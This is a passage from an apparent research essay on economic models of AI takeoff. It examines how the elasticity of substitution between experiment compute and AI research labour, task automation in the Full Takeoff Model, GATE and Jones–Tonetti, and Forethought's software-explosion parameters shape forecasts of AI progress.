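where k is capital per worker (here, compute per unit of cognitive labour), σ₀ is the elasticity at the baseline, and ψ says how strongly σ responds to the mix. With ψ = 1 this is a function that Revankar published in 1971. Its σ changes in a straight line with k and can never cross one. A σ that starts below one stays below it.

Revankar's function happens to do what Jones's hypothesis requires. During a software explosion, k collapses, and σ rises towards one. If σ₀ is 0.71 (the equivalent of ρ = −0.4) and α is 0.5, the function works out as

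F = K^(7/12)·(1.2L − 0.2K)^(5/12)

with both inputs equal to one at the baseline. When labour has risen a hundredfold, σ is 0.997 and research is 7.3 times as fast. There is no ceiling, because for large L each further one per cent of labour raises the pace by about 0.42 per cent (own arithmetic). The CES function with the same σ and the same slope at the baseline gives 3.9 and a ceiling of 5.7.

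The modeller has to estimate both σ₀ and ψ. σ depends on how sharply the output curve bends. ψ is harder to estimate because it depends on how that bend changes from one mix of compute and labour to another, which takes data from a wider range of mixes. The model also has no adjustment time, so the lab gets the full benefit of a higher σ on the day the labour arrives, much faster than in the process Jones describes.

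Evidence from the wider economy points the other way. Growiec and Muck fitted their functions to American data since the Second World War and rejected a constant σ. It stayed around 0.8 to 0.9 until the 1980s and then declined, and it was higher when there was more capital per worker, after adjusting for technology. If AI research behaved in the same way, σ would fall as labour became abundant. Their estimates of ψ for this branch lie between −5 and −8. With ψ = −5 and σ₀ = 0.71, σ would reach zero after labour had risen by only 28 per cent (own arithmetic). That is not a believable forecast for an AI lab, since the estimate comes from an economy whose mix of capital and labour changed slowly and mostly towards more capital. Still, the estimates do not support setting ψ = 1 for the sake of a convenient limit.

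Other functions in the family let σ cross one. In one, σ is proportional to a power of k. If σ starts at 0.71 and reaches one when labour has risen a hundredfold, it reaches 1.4 when labour has risen ten-thousandfold (own arithmetic). Compute and labour would then be substitutes. This is a much stronger claim than Jones's, and it would follow from a parameter chosen to fit the first hundredfold increase.

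### Modelling the change of methods

A third approach models the reorganisation itself, so that the rise in σ comes out as a result. In León-Ledesma and Satchi's model, firms choose a technique from a frontier and pay to change it. The elasticity after they have finished is

σ_long = σ_short + (1 − σ_short)²/(1 − σ_short − η)

where η measures the curvature of the frontier on logarithmic axes. With a σ_short of 0.5, a straight frontier (η = 0) gives a σ_long of one, an η of −0.5 gives 0.75, and an η of 0.25 gives 1.5 (own arithmetic). The formula holds only while η is below 1 − σ_short. Beyond that, firms would do better to jump to one end of the frontier.

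How fast the elasticity rises depends on the cost of changing technique, which León-Ledesma and Satchi express as lost output. They estimate from American data that shifting the relative efficiency of capital and labour by 1 per cent in a quarter costs about 0.1 per cent of that quarter's output. The cost rises roughly with the square of the speed, so a 10 per cent shift in one quarter costs about 9.5 per cent of output, and firms spread the change over many quarters. At 10 per cent a quarter, adapting to a hundredfold change in the mix would take eleven years (own arithmetic). An AI lab could surely move faster than the American economy, but a modeller would need an estimate of its costs. The lab would have the long-run elasticity from the start if there were no costs, and unlimited costs would keep it at the short-run elasticity forever.

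This approach avoids the main faults of the timetable. σ rises only if firms have something to adapt to, and firms that see a change coming can start adapting before it arrives. In a takeoff, a lab that expected to automate its research next year could begin redesigning its methods now.

León-Ledesma and Satchi also simulated an economy in which σ starts at 0.2 and approaches one, then estimated a single elasticity from the simulated data with an ordinary regression. The estimate was 0.6, which is neither the short-run nor the long-run value. An estimate of 0.6 from an AI lab in the middle of reorganising would be just as hard to interpret.

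A takeoff model could use a simpler version of the same idea, which keeps the normalised CES function but moves its baseline. The baseline is the mix of inputs that the lab's current methods were designed for, and it follows the actual mix with a delay. Suppose labour grows a hundredfold every year, ρ_short is −0.4, and the frontier, meaning output with fully adapted methods, is a Cobb-Douglas function with α = 0.5. If methods lag by three months, research runs 6 per cent below the pace that up-to-date methods would allow. If they lag by a year, it runs 61 per cent below (own arithmetic). The loss lasts as long as labour keeps growing at this rate, whereas the timetable treats reorganisation as something that a lab completes once. This version needs only ρ_short, the lag and the shape of the frontier. But it has no ceiling unless the modeller chooses a point where the frontier ends, and that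 point is as uncertain as the ceiling was.

### A constant ρ with another term

A modeller can also leave ρ alone and let each unit of compute go further:

F = [α(mK)^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here m is the number of useful experiments the lab gets from a unit of compute, relative to today. It rises if researchers learn to stop hopeless runs early or to draw conclusions from smaller models. With ρ fixed at −0.4 and labour up a hundredfold, an m of about 3 brings the pace of research to 10 times today's, the same as raising ρ to zero (own arithmetic). Cutting the compute per experiment to a third seems a modest gain to expect from a hundred times the research labour.

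The two descriptions match at that point but diverge afterwards. If labour rises another hundredfold and m stays at 3, research reaches about 16 times its starting pace, compared with 100 times if ρ = 0. To match that, m would have to rise to about 22. The ceiling is now 5.7 times m, so it rises only if experiments need less compute (own arithmetic).

A practical advantage of this version is that a lab could measure m by tracking how much compute it uses to settle a question of a given difficulty, whereas ρ has to be inferred from how output responds to inputs. However, it is difficult to decide which experiments are equivalent. If the experiments that matter are near the frontier, m may not rise at all when algorithms improve because, as Whitfill and Wu argue, the largest training run grows too. And if m depends on the level of software, part of the feedback loop runs through compute, and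 the modeller has to avoid counting the same improvement again in the idea-production law.

### What takeoff models use

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no takeoff model in which ρ is an explicit function of time. The searches did not cover forums, blogs or the documentation of the large simulation models, so such a model may exist. The models they found hold the elasticity fixed, leave out experiment compute, or let some other quantity change.

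Whitfill and Wu assume a constant σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets σ between compute and scientists to one and uses the general CES function only as a sensitivity check. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) has no separate input for experiments. Its AI labour equals compute multiplied by software efficiency, compute stays roughly fixed, and all the exponents are constant.

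*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) comes closer to the last of the four approaches. It sets the pace of research to the square root of research compute multiplied by a productivity term. That term grows tenfold between the point when AI can replace a company's coders and the point when it surpasses top human experts in every scientific field. (The paper writes ρ for the term's growth. This ρ is unrelated to the substitution parameter.) The tenfold rise covers everything that better AI contributes, including more labour, better ideas and any change in methods, so a reader cannot tell how much easier substitution becomes. Together with the growth of compute, this rise produces an 18-month takeoff.

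Tadepalli keeps σ constant at 0.61 but lets automation shift the weights in the function, which raises the limit on how much research AI could do with unlimited inference compute. That limit is about 6 times the output of the human researchers alone when AI can do half of the research tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90 per cent (own arithmetic from his formula). The scarce input in his model is human labour, but the same approach would work for experiment compute if new methods made experiments unnecessary for some research tasks.

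Cunningham and colleagues work with the percentage by which algorithmic progress rises when AI capability rises by one per cent, rather than choosing a function. They argue that the function's shape depends on how much intelligence helps research, which nobody understands well. They allow the percentage to change, and warn that it may fall if experiment compute or some other input becomes a bottleneck.

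A similar measure for labour would help test Jones's hypothesis in an AI lab. In the worked example above, one per cent more labour initially raises research by 0.5 per cent. After a hundredfold increase in labour, one per cent more raises research by 0.14 per cent if ρ is still −0.4, 0.21 per cent if τ is three years, and 0.5 per cent if the lab has fully reorganised (own arithmetic). A lab that tracked this number as its AI workforce grew could see whether its methods were adapting to the extra labour, although it would still have to separate the effect of reorganisation from the effects of smarter models and cheaper experiments.

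## Task-based models: the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Some takeoff simulations divide work into many tasks, which AI takes over one after another. Two examples are the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson built for his 2023 report, and GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in 2025. In both, a shortage of human workers matters less as the simulation runs because fewer tasks still need people. The substitution parameter ρ stays constant in both models, though this change can look like a rising elasticity of substitution.

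### How the Full Takeoff Model runs

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a model built around three CES functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. All three take capital, human labour and effective compute as inputs, along with the current level of automation. The model uses their output at each step to calculate the levels of capital, compute and automation at the next step. Human labour and general productivity follow paths set outside the model.

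The feedback loop starts with the largest AI training run, whose size determines which tasks AI can perform. That size, measured in effective compute, depends on spending, the number of computing operations (FLOP) a dollar buys, and software efficiency. As AI takes over tasks, research on chips and software speeds up and GDP rises. Companies can then afford a larger run, which lets AI do more tasks. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson says he assumed that AI can automate hardware and software research somewhat more easily than the rest of the economy, which makes takeoff faster.

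Davidson's median guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. His best guess is that training it to do 20 per cent of tasks would take a ten-thousandth as much, or 10^32 FLOP. The model's code uses these two figures to set the requirements for other shares of tasks, so automation begins at 10^30 FLOP and reaches half of all tasks at about 5 × 10^33 (own arithmetic). When he wrote the full *Takeoff speeds report*, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and he thought AI could automate less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks.

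With this spacing, oddly, raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks can make the easiest tasks easier to automate. If you multiply Davidson's training compute requirement for the hardest tasks by a thousand but keep his 20 per cent threshold, the code lowers the start of automation from 10^30 to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP (own arithmetic).

AI also needs enough computing power to replace all the people doing a task. If people write a billion emails a day, they move to other work in the model only once AI systems can write more than a billion a day. Earlier automation raises this threshold. If the former email writers have all taken up coding, for example, it takes more AI labour to replace the coders.

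### Two kinds of substitution

Within a task that AI can perform, AI and human labour are perfect substitutes. Different tasks are complements, so even unlimited coding can't make up for a shortage of experiment design. The CES function across tasks therefore needs its own substitution parameter, written here as ρ_task to distinguish it from the ρ between cognitive labour and experiment compute. Davidson's best guess for research tasks is ρ_task = −0.5, equivalent to an elasticity of 0.67.

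If AI can do a share f of the tasks, and people and AI systems each spread themselves evenly over their own tasks, total cognitive labour is

L = [f^(1−ρ_task)·N^ρ_task + (1 − f)^(1−ρ_task)·H^ρ_task]^(1/ρ_task)

where N is the amount of AI labour and H the amount of human labour. This is a simplified version of the calculation, but it contains the part that matters here. As in Tadepalli's model, automation changes only the weights, and ρ_task stays the same.

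Suppose a lab has 100 units of AI labour and one unit of human labour (own arithmetic). If AI can do 20 per cent of the tasks, the lab has 1.9 times as much cognitive labour as its people would provide alone. Doubling the AI labour would add less than 1 per cent, because people are the bottleneck on the other 80 per cent of tasks. If AI becomes able to do half of the tasks, cognitive labour rises to 6.6 times the human level with the same AI labour and people. AI's share of the value of cognitive labour rises from 1.2 to 9.1 per cent.

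To check whether σ has risen as well, we can double human wages relative to the cost of AI labour and hold f fixed. At σ = 0.67, the lab responds by using 59 per cent more AI labour per person, whether AI can do 20 per cent of the tasks or half of them (own arithmetic). So σ has not risen, but people are now essential to fewer tasks.

Anyone estimating σ from a lab's records could easily confuse these two changes. If f rises from 20 to 50 per cent while relative prices stay the same, the lab will use four times as much AI labour per person (own arithmetic). An economist unaware of the automation would see a large change in the mix of inputs with no change in prices to explain it.

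### Equipment and experiments

Davidson counts experiments among the tasks that need equipment, so automating cognitive tasks doesn't remove the equipment bottleneck. He set the substitution parameters so that physical infrastructure limits GDP much more than it limits research. He bases this on a thought experiment about uploading the smartest human minds to computers and running billions of copies at a hundred times human speed. He thinks the copies could speed up research a great deal, but with today's technology they couldn't raise the output of goods and services by nearly as much.

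In the model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if capital and technology stay fixed. In a two-input CES function, that ceiling implies ρ = −0.5 if capital has a weight of 0.5, and about −0.76 if it has a weight of 0.35 (own arithmetic). Davidson's ρ for equipment in research is closer to zero. The thought experiment gives a reason for the difference between research and GDP, but it is one person's judgement about a situation nobody has observed.

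The following table shows how the two limits combine. It uses Davidson's ρ_task of −0.5 for the tasks, but a ρ of −0.2 and an α of 0.5 for experiment compute, which come from Forethought's discussion and not from his model. Human labour and experiment compute stay fixed, and AI labour is unlimited. (All figures are own arithmetic.)

| Share of cognitive research tasks AI can do | Ceiling on cognitive labour | Ceiling on research pace |
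|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 8 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10.4 |
| 100% | none | 32 |

Full automation removes the limit on cognitive labour, but the pace of research still cannot exceed 32 because the lab needs to run experiments. During the transition to full automation, the maximum pace rises more than twentyfold even though both substitution parameters stay constant. Someone who fitted a single CES function to the whole period would probably conclude that labour had become a better substitute for compute.

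In the Full Takeoff Model, computing power grows during the takeoff because companies spend more on chips and hardware research makes the chips better. The model's median takeoff of about three years therefore doesn't show how fast software would improve on today's chips alone.

The model's fixed list of tasks leaves out new kinds of work that may appear and that AI can't do. Davidson suggests allowing for these by choosing a lower ρ_task and by counting the new tasks when estimating how much training compute full automation needs. This may move the results in the right direction, but ρ_task then no longer measures substitution alone, so evidence about substitution can't show whether its value is right.

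### GATE puts money into research

GATE is a model of the world economy in which a planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. According to Epoch AI's documentation, investment in AI pays for chips, hardware research and software research. These increase effective compute, which automates more tasks and raises output. The higher output then pays for more investment.

The planner buys software research with money. GATE's research function doesn't distinguish researchers from experiments, so it has no elasticity of substitution between them. In the notation of the idea-production law, it is

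dS/dt = θ·S^φ·I^λ

where I is annual spending on software research. (Epoch AI writes the equation for the growth rate of S, so its φ has a different meaning.) AI affects research only indirectly, by making the economy richer. The model has no variable for the number of AI researchers.

By default, λ is 0.14. Epoch AI starts from a value of about 0.4, estimated from the chess program Stockfish, whose development is unusually well recorded, and multiplies it by 0.35 to allow for price effects. Spending a thousand times as much therefore makes software improve only 2.6 times as fast (own arithmetic). In the earlier two-input example with ρ = −0.4, a thousandfold rise in labour alone made research 4.9 times as fast. A low λ can therefore slow research as much as a severe compute bottleneck, though for a different reason and without ever putting a ceiling on speed.

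GATE caps software efficiency, by default at 10,000 times its level at the start of 2025. Progress slows as software approaches the cap: at 100 times the 2025 level, software improves at half the rate it otherwise would. The default cap allows software to contribute four orders of magnitude of effective compute, one fewer than Forethought's threshold for a software intelligence explosion. The documentation describes the cap as highly speculative and gives a possible range of 100 to 10^12, so the absence of such an explosion in a default run is weak evidence about whether one could happen.

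The starting budget is also strange for a model that might have a compute bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates spending on software research at 5 billion dollars a year by multiplying 50,000 researchers by salaries of 100,000 dollars, on the grounds that researchers' effort is currently the main driver of better algorithms. The estimate leaves out the cost of experiments. If labs need experiments as well as researchers, a model that starts from salaries and then adds money can't show when the experiments would run short.

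### Tasks, capital and frictions in GATE

GATE does have a substitution parameter for the tasks that workers do in the wider economy. By default, ρ_task is −0.65, an elasticity of about 0.61, which is also the value Tadepalli uses. Epoch AI based this default on a 2019 study by Michael Knoblach and colleagues, which put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch AI converted both ends into substitution parameters and took roughly the middle.

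The order of these steps affects the result. The midpoint of the elasticities themselves is 0.66, which corresponds to a ρ_task of about −0.52. When AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise total labour about 350-fold with GATE's default value and about 870-fold with this value (own arithmetic). The study supports both choices equally well. Epoch AI considers a much wider range for ρ_task, from −0.2 to −5.

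Labour substitutes for capital far more easily in GATE than in the Full Takeoff Model. GATE combines the two in a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.35 on capital, so there is no limit on how far labour can make up for missing capital. With capital fixed, a thousandfold rise in labour would increase output 89-fold (own arithmetic), compared with Davidson's limit of about fourfold. The comparison isn't exact, because GATE's labour includes physical work and Davidson's figure is for cognitive work only, but a gap this large shows how much a growth forecast can depend on what the modeller treats as the bottleneck.

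GATE also lets runtime compute substitute for training compute. Running an AI system with 100 times as much compute has the same effect on its abilities as training it with ten times as much, for up to five orders of magnitude of extra runtime compute. This substitution affects how soon AI can take over a task, but not the supply of compute for experiments.

The model includes several frictions. The cost of adding chips rises steeply if the planner adds them quickly, because new chip factories take about two years to build. One optional setting adds uncertainty about whether AI can ever automate every task. Another prevents people from changing tasks, while the default lets them move instantly and without cost. Epoch AI says neither extreme is realistic and compares them to see how much reallocation matters.

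In an example from the documentation, ρ_task is −0.5 and AI does an unlimited amount of work on a third of the tasks. Output rises 2.25-fold if the people who used to do those tasks do not move to the remaining ones, and 3.4-fold (own arithmetic) if they do. Reallocation multiplies the limit on output by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks automated, because the same number of people now share the remaining tasks. This factor is 1.25 when AI does 20 per cent of the tasks and 10 when it does 90 per cent.

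Davidson also assumes that people move instantly to the tasks AI can't yet do, which he admits is unrealistic. He expects delays to matter less in AI research than elsewhere, because AI is more likely to take over parts of a researcher's job than the whole job at once. That seems reasonable for the early stages. But once AI does 90 per cent of research tasks, most of the benefit depends on whether people who used to do other tasks can do the remaining 10 per cent well.

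GATE's frictions slow the supply of chips, the willingness to invest or the movement of workers. Jones's hypothesis concerns a different delay, the time a lab needs to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs. GATE has no variable for research methods, and ρ_task stays at −0.65 however long the simulation runs.

### Weak links across the economy

A similar model by economists predicts a much slower transition. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) estimates how much automation contributed to past American growth and uses the results to simulate the future. (Charles Jones also proposed the long-run hypothesis. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.) They call tasks "weak links" because total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task.

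Jones and Tonetti set σ across tasks at 0.3, which corresponds to a ρ_task of about −2.3. The table below compares this with the other two models. It shows how far total output across tasks could rise above the level with no automation if machines did an unlimited amount of work on the automated tasks and people moved freely to the rest. (All figures are own arithmetic from the simplified function above.)

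| Share of tasks automated | Full Takeoff Model, research tasks (ρ_task = −0.5) | GATE (ρ_task = −0.65) | Jones and Tonetti (ρ_task = −2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 8 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 346 | 27 |
| 99% | 1,000,000 | 119,000 | 720 |

The models differ little when AI does only a few tasks but enormously when it does nearly all of them, so we will learn little from the early stages of automation about which value is right. In every column, the limit disappears once no task needs people.

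Jones and Tonetti set σ across tasks at 0.3, below the usual estimates of σ between capital and labour, because those estimates include two responses. If wages double relative to the cost of machines, firms use more machines on the tasks that are already automated, and they also automate some tasks that people did before. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as an upper limit on σ across tasks, and they cite Oberfield and Raval's range of 0.5 to 0.7 as consistent with their lower value.

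For example, suppose half of all tasks are automated and σ across tasks is 0.3. If wages double and the set of automated tasks stays the same, firms use 23 per cent more capital per worker. If the higher wages also lead firms to automate another 5 per cent of all tasks, capital per worker rises by 50 per cent instead. An economist would then measure a σ of 0.59 between capital and labour, almost twice the value across tasks (own arithmetic, treating the tasks as otherwise alike).

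This qualifies the distinction between changing task shares and a changing σ. If higher wages cause the automation, it is part of how firms substitute capital for labour, and it makes the long-run elasticity between them higher than the short-run one. That is close to Jones's older idea about techniques. In the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a new task becomes automatable when a training run reaches a certain size, regardless of wages. A rise in f for that reason is a change in technology. Counting it as substitution would overstate how well a lab could respond to a compute shortage with its existing technology.

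The argument also suggests that GATE's default ρ_task allows too much substitution. GATE bases this value on estimated elasticities between capital and labour across the whole economy, which probably include some switching of tasks from people to machines. It also models that switching separately, so if Jones and Tonetti are right, it counts part of the benefit twice. Their objection applies less strongly to Davidson's value for research tasks, which describes a different kind of work, but that is not evidence for his value.

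Jones and Tonetti also cite computers' falling share of income as evidence that tasks are complements. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently. When σ is below one, an input's share of income falls as the input becomes abundant. But the share also depends on how many tasks computers take over, and it rose in the late 1990s while computers were already getting cheaper. The trend supports a σ below one but doesn't show that it is as low as 0.3.

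### How fast the weak links disappear

To measure automation since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated in each period, a step they call heroic. They found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They calculate that 87 per cent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little, because the slowly improving tasks, or weak links, limit total output. Most of the gain therefore came from using machines for more tasks.

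Their equations also allow a rough estimate of how fast automation went. Labour-augmenting productivity grows at least as fast as the sum of people's own improvement, other productivity growth, and the rate of automation divided by (1 − σ). It grew by 2.3 per cent a year, and the first two terms of the sum added up to about −0.1 per cent. If the two sides are equal, businesses automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year (own arithmetic). At that rate, going from 20 to 90 per cent automation would take more than 120 years. Davidson's median for going from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks is about three years.

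Automation speeds up in the simulations because it produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, incomes become infinite around 2060. Tasks are complements in both cases, so the difference comes from how quickly machines improve and take over the remaining tasks. The second result shows that strong complementarity delays a growth explosion without ruling it out, though the infinite income is not a literal forecast.

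These results describe the whole economy, and AI research could differ in either direction. Its tasks are mostly cognitive, so AI might take them over much faster than the tasks of farmers or shop assistants. But automation doesn't remove the weak link of running experiments, because AI systems need chips to run them just as human researchers do.

Jones and Tonetti's framework suggests how a change in research methods could enter a task-based model. They keep the list of tasks fixed and let people invent new procedures for each one. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, but they have done it by hand, with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Similarly, a lab might learn to answer a question by reasoning from old results instead of running a new experiment. Neither the Full Takeoff Model nor GATE includes this kind of change in method.

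Its effect could be large. Suppose half of all research tasks need experiment compute, ρ between tasks is −0.5, and cognitive labour is unlimited. If new procedures reduced that share to a quarter of all tasks, the lab could concentrate its chips on half as many tasks, and its maximum research pace would rise eightfold (own arithmetic), even though σ would still be 0.67. A modeller who expects labs to reorganise around scarce compute could therefore keep the elasticity fixed and estimate how many kinds of experiment better reasoning could replace.

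## Software-only models: where the compute limit enters

Several models leave out chip purchases and the wider economy and estimate how fast software could improve on the hardware a lab already has. If experiment compute limits research, their equations have to include that limit. Some models represent it with an elasticity of substitution, but in others the modeller lowers a number before the simulation starts to account for it, which a reader can easily miss.

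### The condition for an explosion

Suppose AI systems do all of a lab's research and the lab gets no new chips. According to the idea-production law, software grows at the rate θ·S^(φ−1)·F^λ, which is its speed of improvement divided by its level. If software gets 1 per cent better, the same chips can run about 1 per cent more AI researchers. Let s be the percentage by which research input F rises when cognitive labour rises by 1 per cent. An improvement of 1 per cent in software then changes the growth rate by φ − 1 + λs per cent, so progress accelerates as long as

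φ + λ·s > 1

Whitfill and Wu derive three conditions for explosive growth on fixed hardware. They follow from what happens to s as labour grows without limit.

| Elasticity of substitution | s in the long run | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| σ < 1 | 0 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | 1 − α | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| σ > 1 | 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is above one, compute eventually hardly matters, and each extra 1 per cent of labour adds nearly 1 per cent to research input. When σ equals one, each extra 1 per cent of labour adds 1 − α per cent, however much labour there already is. When σ is below one, research input approaches its ceiling and extra labour adds almost nothing. The growth rate can then keep rising only if φ is above one, meaning that each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find.

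If φ were above one, a fixed team of human researchers with a fixed stock of chips could produce an explosion without any AI labour. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and industry studies that estimate φ to be well below one support that view. Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software explosion is plausible if σ is above one and implausible if it is below.

The median forecast in Forethought's simulation of a software explosion corresponds to φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5. With these values, the left-hand side of the condition is 1.35 if σ is above one, 1.05 if σ equals one and 0.75 if σ is below one (own arithmetic). The first two results predict an explosion and the third rules it out.

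In this model, the quality of algorithms explodes, and with it the number of AI researchers the chips can run. For intelligence to explode, Whitfill and Wu must also assume that AI keeps getting smarter without limit as effective training compute grows.

### Fast progress without an explosion

The condition for σ < 1 is the same whether ρ is −0.01 or −1, because it describes what happens when labour approaches infinity. A lab with finite labour may still see progress accelerate for a long time. The table below shows how far labour could grow before acceleration ended, starting from a mix of inputs at which s is 0.5. (All figures are own arithmetic, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6.)

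| ρ | Growth in labour before acceleration ends, φ = 0.75 | The same, φ = 0.875 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.3-fold | 28-fold |
| −0.2 | 5.4-fold | 790-fold |
| −0.1 | 29-fold | 630,000-fold |
| −0.01 | 4 × 10^14-fold | about 10^58-fold |

The last row still has a compute limit, but software would probably reach physical limits long before the compute one mattered. With φ = 0.75 and ρ = −0.4, by contrast, acceleration would end almost as soon as it began.

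Progress can also be fast while it slows. Forethought defines full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies cognitive labour by 900. It assumes software was doubling every three months before automation. With ρ = −0.2 and φ = 0.75, automation makes research about four times as fast, so software at first doubles in a little over three weeks. Progress slows from the first day because s has already fallen to 0.2. Software still doubles about nine times in the first year, a 500-fold improvement, compared with four doublings at the old pace (own arithmetic).

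Research input would eventually near its ceiling, and each doubling of software would then take 19 per cent longer than the last (own arithmetic). Software would keep improving, because the ceiling limits the speed of research, not the level software can reach. A σ below one therefore rules out an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's sense, but software could still improve enough in a year to look like an explosion to most people.

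### Eth and Davidson: one number for the returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from a toy model without experiments. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After this first doubling, which takes two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take two researchers three months and then four researchers four and a half months, so progress slows. But if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency goes to infinity within eight months.

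Eth and Davidson summarise the outcome with the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below. In the notation of the idea-production law, r is λ/(1 − φ) when labour is the only input.

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They raise this to roughly 1 to 4 because it leaves out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. Eth and Davidson then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware was growing during the years the data cover and would not be growing in a software explosion.

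The compute limit enters only through that last reduction. Eth and Davidson give two reasons for the reduction. More hardware allowed more and larger experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in the data may be due to compute. Researchers may also have made the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and on fixed hardware there would be no new scales to explore.

Davidson later wrote, in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, that the report had assumed ρ = 0, which is the Cobb-Douglas case. The report never states this as an equation, but its treatment of compute is consistent with it. In a Cobb-Douglas function, fixing compute multiplies r by 1 − α a single time. The report's cut in r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 matches α = 0.5, although Eth and Davidson reached it by judgement. If ρ were below zero, r would keep falling as AI labour became more abundant.

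### Davidson and Houlden: a fixed weight inside two parameters

Davidson and Tom Houlden wrote the follow-up, Forethought's simulation, which has an explicit place for compute. Research input is a Cobb-Douglas function of cognitive labour and experiment compute, with compute held constant. (They use α for the weight on labour. Here it remains the weight on compute, and both are 0.5 in their median case.) Two parameters then describe how the speed of progress changes:

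p = λ(1 − α)

r_cog = λ(1 − α)/(1 − φ)

The parameter p is the percentage by which research speeds up when cognitive labour rises by 1 per cent, and r_cog is the returns to software research with compute held fixed. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r_cog − 1)) times as long as the one before. At the median values of p = 0.3 and r_cog = 1.2, progress only just accelerates, with each doubling taking about 3 per cent less time than the last (own arithmetic).

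Both parameters depend on the weight α, and neither α nor ρ changes during the simulation. α doesn't appear explicitly in individual runs, because the simulation draws p and r_cog separately from wide ranges. Compute also affects the size of the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. One of the methods used to estimate this jump relies on the same Cobb-Douglas function and gives a 15-fold increase. With a compute weight of two-thirds instead of a half, it would give a sixfold increase (own arithmetic). The simulation uses values from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

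r_cog does fall during a run, but for a different reason. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has some ultimate limit, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate research. Every doubling of software lowers r_cog by the same amount, so that it reaches zero at the limit. From the median start of 1.2, it drops below one a sixth of the way there, and progress begins to slow.

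They admit that returns could get worse much sooner, for example if large improvements need huge experiments that the lab can't run. A faster fall in r_cog would represent a ρ below zero without changing the model's equations, but r_cog would have to fall as labour grows relative to compute, rather than as software approaches its limits.

The main result is about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time. Progress slows from the start in many of the runs behind these probabilities, but compute doesn't cap its speed in any of them.

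### How much of past progress was due to compute?

With σ = 1, the outcome depends on the compute weight. Forethought assumes a value of a half, but the weight can also be estimated from compute's share of research spending. OpenAI reportedly spent about 700 million dollars on salaries and 1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives compute a share of 59 per cent. A fuller count, which excludes non-research staff but includes researchers' equity and other research spending, gives about 75 per cent.

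If we give compute a weight of two-thirds as a compromise, fixing compute cuts the returns to research to a third. Progress would then accelerate only if r had been above three with both inputs growing. It appears to have been much lower, based on rough figures for OpenAI since late 2022. Each year, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models rose about threefold. These rates imply an r of about 0.96 with both inputs growing and 0.32 with compute fixed (own arithmetic).

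This calculation probably understates the returns, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies. Their research inputs probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so counting them would mean the same progress came from less growth in inputs. But the returns would have to be three times as high to change the conclusion.

A spending share also describes only the present mix of inputs. If ρ were −0.2 and the compute weight two-thirds, a thousandfold rise in labour would lower s from 0.33 to 0.11, and returns would be divided by nine instead of three (own arithmetic).

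Forethought's estimates need a different correction, because they compare software progress with the number of researchers alone. Some of that progress was due to growth in experiments. How much to subtract depends on n, the growth rate of the experiment input divided by the growth rate of researchers. In a Cobb-Douglas model, fixing compute multiplies the measured returns by

(1 − α)/[(1 − α) + α·n]

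Forethought lowers r_cog from 4 to 3 at this step. With α = 0.5, that implies an n of one-third, so experiments would have grown only a third as fast as the number of researchers. Forethought then makes two more reductions, one for the fixed scale of hardware and one for returns getting worse by 2030. The table shows the results for other values of α and n, with these two reductions kept in the same proportion (own arithmetic).

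| Compute weight α | Growth of experiments relative to researchers, n | r_cog after fixing compute | Final r_cog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 (implied by Forethought's cut) | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

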